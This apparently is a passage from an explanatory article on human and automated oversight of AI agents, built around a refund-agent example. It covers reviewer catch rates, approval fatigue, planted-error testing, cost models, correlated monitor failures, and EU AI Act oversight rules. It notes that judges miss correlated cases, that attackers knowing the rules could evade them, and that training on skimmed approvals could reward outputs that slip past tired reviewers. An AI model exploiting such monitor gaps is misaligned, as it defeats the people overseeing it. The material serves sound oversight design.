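Most participants who missed an error had checked something. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants also rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A shop that asked employees how sure they were about each refund would learn little about which decisions to recheck.

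Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The type of error mattered more than Python skill, with success rates from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall average of 39% would change with a different set of errors.

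Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how to present an agent's work to a reviewer. Their agent answered questions by browsing the web, and its interface listed every step with screenshots. In one task from the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed.

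A second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the formats may not account for the whole gap. But the participants' explanations suggest why flowcharts did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, although an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

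The third study added requirements, assumptions and evidence links to the original interface, and tested the revised version on 12 new participants. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside requirements raised participants' confidence. The interface showed a mark whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, whether or not it had.

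Both studies are small and used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on such tasks or on purely conceptual arguments. Field data have a different weakness, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

### Do reviewers get worse with practice?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the first half of their record and 36.8% in the second. Their average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell by half.

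Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. They note that the pull requests didn't get smaller, and that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

But better code would produce much the same pattern, because reviewers have less to comment on and more reason to approve when agents make fewer mistakes. The researchers try to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, but the two increase together for any one person, so the separation is unreliable. They acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified. Reviewers also took longer to respond, a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, but this includes the time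 a pull request spent waiting and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge each of an agent's actions while pursuing their own goals, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users begin to approve actions without looking, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work the agent does for them, and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which a more reliable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

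Poor review could also make later agents worse, according to the paper. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, training could favour whatever gets past a tired reviewer, such as plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't document a case of it.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they answer that these help, but that a tired reviewer won't read them and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports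 this second reply, since a clearer interface raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts in one session, which is too short a time to lose programming skill. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and studies of people writing or learning with AI. To test whether people who review agents lose skill, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and give them errors of known difficulty.

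Reviewers can also improve. Between the two rounds of the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden errors fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to run additional checks, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap, so some of the gain may reflect suspicion that would fade in ordinary work.

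The same experiment suggests that the extra care people take after a visible failure might fade quickly. When a hidden error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### When review is worth an employee's time

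Human review can still be useful if the shop doesn't ask too much of it. The employee needs evidence that is quick to inspect, few enough cases to inspect each one properly, and the power to stop the refund.

Jarmak recommends making it easy to challenge whether the agent is correct. For a refund, the screen could show the proposed $84 beside the purchase price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds on the order, all taken directly from the database. It could also list what the agent assumed or couldn't find. The reviewer could then compare the amounts in a few seconds. Piecing them together from a long conversation takes minutes, and a busy employee will be tempted to skip the check.

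Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. For a refund, the employee would read the customer's message and the order record and enter an amount, and the software would then show whether the agent's amount matched. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the employee's, but it removes much of the time the agent saves, so it makes most sense for large or unusual refunds. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

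The number of cases determines how long an employee can spend on each. At a wage of $25 an hour, the $5 review in the earlier examples pays for 12 minutes. Reviewing 500 refunds a week would then take 100 hours, or two and a half full-time employees. One full-time employee reviewing them all would have less than five minutes for each. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding an error adds time, so this doesn't prove that longer reviews would have caught more, but leaving no time for them can only cause reviewers to miss more errors.

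The shop can shorten the queue by letting software check everything that doesn't need judgment and by grouping related drafts. Mitchell and colleagues also propose giving reviewers breaks, shifts and a rotation of tasks, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from an approval. An employee whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason not to look for problems.

Finally, a rejection has to change what happens next. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate that controls whether the work can continue. Suppose the payment program pays all drafts at midnight, including those nobody has reviewed. When the queue is long, many drafts will be paid without review. The program should pay only drafts with a recorded approval, even though some customers will wait longer.

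Anthropic makes auto mode the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Such changes are rarer than ordinary commands, and the person responsible usually knows what the change is supposed to do.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A business can test how well its employees review work by planting errors in their queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. The experiment with 1,053 testers used the same method, with one planted error per tester.

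1. The shop collects refunds that it knows to be wrong, preferably real mistakes from the past, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or an order that didn't qualify.
2. The software turns them into drafts that look like any others and mixes them into the queue at random.
3. Employees review the queue as usual. If one of them approves a planted draft, the software records the miss and discards the draft, so no money moves.
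4. The share of planted errors that employees reject is the estimated catch rate.

If employees reject 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. The shop can use that rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If employees rejected 63 real wrong refunds over the same period, there were probably about 90 in the queue (63/0.7), and about 27 went out. This estimate will be wrong if the planted errors are much easier or harder to spot than the real ones. For example, a planted draft for $8,400 instead of $84 is easy to notice and would make the reviewers look better than they are.

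Planting too many errors also distorts the result. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, employees see mistakes much more often than usual and may become more alert. Planting errors less often avoids this, but the test takes longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline as large as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, a shop would need about 100 planted errors early in its employees' shifts and another 100 late in them.

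Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate check, in which a second employee reviews a sample of the rejected drafts without knowing the first decision. Without this check, a reviewer who rejects nearly everything would look excellent.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could turn into a performance score. Reviewers who fear the score may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of checking the refunds. The method would be fairer if employers told reviewers in advance that the queue contains planted errors and showed them each one they missed. This would also give reviewers the kind of feedback that preceded the improvement in the Python experiment.

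Measuring the catch rate also lets the shop correct the costs in the previous section. There, it reviewed the 500 least certain of 1,000 refunds, and employees found all 180 errors among them, for a total cost of $4,180. If they catch only 70%, another 54 wrong refunds go out and the cost rises to $8,716. Reviewing 500 is still the cheapest option in that table, but a refund is now worth reviewing only if its chance of error is above 8.5%, rather than 6%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold would be 44%.

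## Choosing where to put each check

How often human reviewers catch mistakes affects which refunds are worth reviewing. A builder can choose other checks the same way, by comparing the harm each one prevents with the time and money it takes.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the check's catch rate and *H* the harm from a wrong action that nothing stops. On average, the check prevents *edH* of harm per action. It costs *c* to run and *w* in delay. If it also stops a share *s* of good actions, and each of these false alarms costs *F*, the check pays when

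*edH* > *c* + (1 − *e*)*sF* + *w*.

Suppose 5% of the refunds a shop's agent issues are wrong, each wrong one costs $400, and a review costs $3. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves the shop an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $400, or $16, per refund reviewed. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the saving is only $2.72, so the shop loses an average of 28 cents on each review. The break-even catch rate is 15%.

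False alarms and delay raise the break-even point slightly. If reviewers wrongly stop 2% of good refunds at a cost of $5 each, that adds about 10 cents per refund. If waiting drives away one customer in 200, and a customer is worth $40, that adds another 20 cents. The catch rate then has to be at least 16.5%. (*H* should also exclude the cost of putting a caught error right, which the shop pays either way.)

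The catch rate can fall when the shop asks for more reviews. Jarmak argues that it is rational for reviewers to skim when the consequences of a missed error feel remote, and that an organisation doesn't gain reviewers just because its agents produce more work. If doubling the number of reviews cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the shop would pay twice as much for review and catch no more errors.

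### When one error leads to others

The basic rule treats errors as separate, but some lead to others. For example, the refund agent might record that a blender has come back to the warehouse when it hasn't, and a later run might read that record and pay for it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this effect in a model of how much of an agent's work to review. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action (*eH* above) and *β* the rate of spread, the cost per action is

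*T*(*a*) = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

The first term is the cost of reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. With *β* = 1.5, an unreviewed action does 2.5 times as much harm when nobody reviews anything as when people review nearly everything.

Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves *c* for each one and adds *h* + 2*βah* in harm. The cost is lowest where these are equal:

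*a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*).

This is a share, so it makes sense only between 0 and 1. If *h* is greater than *c*, the formula gives a negative number and the builder should review everything. If *h* is below *c*/(1 + 2*β*), it gives more than 1 and the builder should review nothing. Reviewing only some of the actions is best between these limits, which for *β* = 1.5 are a quarter of the review cost and the full review cost. Without any spread, the two limits coincide, so the builder should always review either everything or nothing.

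Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which the harm is a third of the review cost, and they put the best share of actions to leave unreviewed at 0.78. The formula gives 0.67 for that ratio, and 0.78 for a ratio of 0.3. The builder in their example should therefore review a third of the actions instead of the roughly one fifth that 0.78 implies.

The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, some errors in reviewed actions also get through. The share of errors that escape is then *u* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), and this should replace *a* in the harm term. Since 1 − *a* equals (1 − *u*)/*d*, the cost becomes

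*T* = (1 − *u*)*c*/*d* + *uh*(1 + *βu*).

This is the original formula with *c*/*d* in place of *c*. A $3 review that catches 80% of errors is therefore equivalent to a perfect $3.75 review. The best value of *u* is (*c*/*d* − *h*)/(2*βh*), but *u* can't fall below 1 − *d*, even if people review everything.

The correction matters most for low-stakes actions. With a $3 review, $1 of expected harm and *β* = 1.5, the builder should review 33% of actions if reviewers are perfect, about 10% if they catch 80% of errors, and none if they catch 75% or less.

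When errors spread, even poor review can be worthwhile for high-stakes actions. In the $400 example, the expected harm per refund is $20. With *β* = 1.5, reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors reduce the total cost per refund from $50 to about $42.70, because each error they catch would have caused others. Under the basic rule, review by the same reviewers was not worthwhile.

So the answer depends on *β*, which Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge nobody has estimated. It's probably close to zero for refunds on unrelated orders and higher for an agent that edits shared records or code. They suggest estimating it by logging an agent's actions for a week. But if the share of reviews stays constant that week, the builder can't separate *β* from *h* and would have to compare periods with different shares.

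They also apply Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that spending on protection should never exceed about 37% of the expected loss. That result depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the last, which isn't generally true of reviewing single actions. For instance, a perfect $3 review of an action with $5 of expected harm costs 60% of the expected loss and still saves $2 overall.

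### Measuring what a second check adds

Suppose one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%. If they fail independently, 2% of errors get past both. If every error that gets past the first also gets past the second, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, including 560 that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that searched an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged each action.

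| Pair of checks | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang measures the overlap by dividing the logarithm of the rate at which both checks miss by the logarithm of the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two independent checks score 2. The rules and the judge score 2.06, while the two judges score 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. Using judges from different developers made little difference. A DeepSeek judge paired with each of the four others scored between 1.31 and 1.43.

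The errors of the rules and judges may still not be independent. Yang detected no link between them but had too few cases to rule one out. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the errors of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. Also, nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write commands that avoid them.

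An independent check can also be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services, which they weren't written to cover. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had let through. A builder should therefore test a proposed check on the errors that existing checks miss, because its catch rate on all errors can be misleading.

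This applies to people too, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the commands that its classifier missed. In Yang's study, one judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, but the study had no human reviewers, so the judge's miss rate is uncertain. It would be 1.4% if people caught all 47, 3.9% if they caught 70% of them, and 9.8% if they caught none.

### Designing the refund agent's checks

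The figures in this example are invented. The shop receives 1,000 requests a week. Having an employee handle a request from start to finish costs $5, and employees get 2% of these requests wrong. Reviewing the agent's draft costs only $3, because the software displays the order record beside it.

The shop takes 30 past requests of each type, with known correct outcomes, and runs the agent five times on each in a sandbox. These 600 runs would cost $366 at the 61 cents per run that Yao and colleagues paid in 2024.

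| Type of request | Requests a week | Failed runs, of 150 | Harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund up to $100 | 600 | 6 (4%) | $84 |
| Order paid for with two cards | 50 | 120 (80%) | $84 |
| Store credit | 250 | 12 (8%) | $10 |
| Card refund above $100 | 100 | 30 (20%) | $400 |

If the agent worked without checks, it would make 104 errors a week and cost the shop $13,576. Employees could handle every request for $6,942, including wages and the harm from their own 20 errors, so the shop would be better off without this agent.

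Next, the shop sorts the failures by whether they recur. For orders paid with two cards, 24 of the 30 test requests failed in all five runs and the other six never failed. The software therefore sends all such orders straight to an employee, which cuts the category's weekly cost from $3,360 to $334. The other three categories have mixed outcomes.

The shop then lists the agent's actions by harm and reversibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three levels. The agent freely performs safe, reversible actions such as searches, notifies the user of recoverable ones, and waits for approval before irreversible or high-stakes ones, including sending money. Under this scheme, an employee would have to approve every card refund, however small. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by the damage they could do and whether anyone can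 undo them. It warns that overly broad categories block safe actions, while very narrow ones are hard to maintain. For the shop, separating card refunds at $100 is enough, because the harm from refunds above and below that amount differs so much.

Before adding any checks, the shop removes choices the agent doesn't need. The refund and credit tools now read the amount from the order record, and the payment system accepts each item only once. Suppose half the errors in the three remaining categories were wrong amounts or duplicates. These changes make those errors impossible and add no cost per request.

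Next, an automatic check compares each draft with the delivery date and the shop's return rules. It catches half of the remaining errors and wrongly blocks 2% of correct drafts. An employee handles whatever it blocks. For card refunds up to $100, the check stops six errors a week that would have cost $504, and blocks about 12 correct drafts. Handling all 18 costs $90, and the employees' own mistakes add about $30, so the check saves $384 a week. For store credit, it would stop five errors that would have cost $50, but it would send employees ten requests, which would also cost $50 to handle. The shop therefore leaves the check off for store credit and accepts the errors.

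Human review comes last, after the automatic check. About 1% of the small card refunds that pass that check are still wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review saves an average of 69 cents but costs $3, so the shop doesn't review these refunds. Of the 93 remaining drafts for refunds above $100, 5 are wrong and a review saves an average of about $17, so an employee reviews them all. Reviewers also wrongly reject 2% of good drafts, and a colleague handles each rejected request from the start.

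| After each step | Expected errors a week | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 104 | $13,576 |
| Employees take two-card orders | 65 | $10,550 |
| Tools set amounts and refuse duplicates | 33 | $5,442 |
| Automatic check on card refunds | 22.5 | $3,149 |
| Human review of refunds above $100 | 18.6 | $1,906 |

The final error count is close to that of employees working alone, at a little over a quarter of the cost. More than half of the remaining errors are $10 mistakes in store credit. The totals leave out the programmers' time and the cost of running the model, which would add about $580 a week at 61 cents per run.

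The agent failed in six of 150 small-refund runs, so its true error rate could be as high as about 9%. Even at that rate, a review would save only about $1.50 per refund after the other steps, so the decision to skip it wouldn't change.

The decision about large refunds is less certain. If reviewers catch 80% of the agent's errors, the agent and its reviewers cost $848 a week for these requests, compared with $1,300 for employees alone. If reviewers caught fewer than about 56%, the shop should stop using the agent for large refunds. It can measure the catch rate by planting errors among the drafts.

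### How much evidence it takes to loosen a check

Suppose the shop switches to a better model and wants to stop reviewing refunds above $100. If the model's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* runs without a failure, which is approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the shop can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1%.

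The shop would need slightly more than that, 320 clean runs, before dropping the review. A $3 review that catches 80% of $400 errors saves more than it costs whenever more than 0.94% of refunds are wrong.

If the evidence comes from ordinary reviews instead of tests with known answers, the shop also has to allow for errors that the reviewers missed. With a catch rate of *d*, finding no errors in *n* reviews gives an upper bound of 3/(*dn*). At a 13.6% catch rate, 300 reviews without a rejection are consistent with an error rate of 7.4%. Leaving aside false alarms and delay, a review stops paying when the error rate falls below *c*/(*dH*). Combining the two expressions gives

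*n* = 3*H*/*c*.

The number of clean reviews needed doesn't depend on the reviewer's catch rate, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors provides weaker evidence but is also less worth keeping. The shop needs 84 clean reviews to stop reviewing $84 refunds, 400 for $400 refunds, and a million for an action that could cost $1 million.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. By this calculation, ten approvals in a row could justify automatic approval for a $10 credit but not for a large refund. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every error. If they never notice one kind of mistake, their approvals are not evidence that the agent doesn't make it.

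The shop should choose *n* before it starts counting. If it restarts the count after every error, even an agent that fails 2% of the time will eventually complete 300 runs without a failure. If the shop finds one error in a planned sample, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, so it would have needed about 630 reviews instead of 400 to reach the same bound. The runs must also cover a range of requests. After loosening a check, the shop should still review a random sample.

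Old records can't fully predict the effect of changing a guardrail, because they don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. In *agent-risk* (2026), researchers let an agent run without blocking anything and saved a copy of its sandbox before every action that a monitor rated as risky. They then restarted the agent only from the points where a proposed guardrail would have refused an action. For two guardrails, the predicted rates of harm were within 1.5 percentage points of the rates in live tests. Once they had the original records, this took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both guardrails live. Their approval rule, set in advance, required the 95% bounds to put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. A shop would need a far stricter limit on harm, but it could use the same form of rule.

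A change to the model, the prompt or the tools can invalidate earlier evidence about a check as well as about the agent. When Yang used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, it missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The way Yang presented the cases also mattered. Older records attributed to Sonnet 4.6 show 38 misses and 6 false alarms. A shop that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would have had fewer complaints about blocked refunds, and might not have noticed that more errors were getting through.

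The model can also change without the builder knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the version name recorded with each call. Builders should log that name and rerun their tests whenever it changes.

The agent also needs new tests when it gets a new kind of user. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that controls sufficient when one organisation runs every agent don't carry over to dealings with other organisations' agents. If customers start sending their own agents to request refunds, tests with simulated people may no longer predict what happens.

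### Limits set by the worst harm or by law

Suppose the refund agent can also change the bank account that receives the shop's sales, and one in every million of its actions sends $1 million to the wrong account. The average loss is $1 per action, so under the basic rule a $3 review isn't worth its cost even if it catches every error, but the shop might not survive a single $1 million loss.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately for this reason. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which better results elsewhere can't offset.

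Rare catastrophes are also nearly impossible to rule out by testing. To show that the bank account error happens less than once in a million actions, the shop would need about three million actions without the error. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion flight hours without such an error. The shop should therefore not give the agent permission to change the account.

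The worst case should determine a limit only where the shop couldn't absorb the loss. Almost any action could contribute to some disaster, and a shop that guarded against all of them would never pay a refund. In the invented example, the agent pays out about $13,000 in card refunds on an average day. A daily limit of $20,000 would rarely interfere with this, and it would cap the loss if the agent began paying every request it received.

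The law sets some limits regardless of the costs. Darapaneni and colleagues model these by setting the unreviewed share of certain actions to zero. One example is a decision with legal effect on a person, which they include because of Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. They overstate the rule, since Article 22 has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

The EU's AI Act sets a broader duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Under the text published by the European Commission, the people responsible must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour and remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. For remote biometric identification, such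 as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly beforehand, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

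*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An ordinary shop's refund agent probably falls outside them, but an agent that screens job applicants could fall within them. The postponement doesn't cover every duty. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which can apply to a refund agent too.

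Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that warning reviewers doesn't ensure that they find errors. A company that will have to comply could start planting errors now and measuring how many its reviewers catch, which would give it some evidence of whether their oversight is effective.
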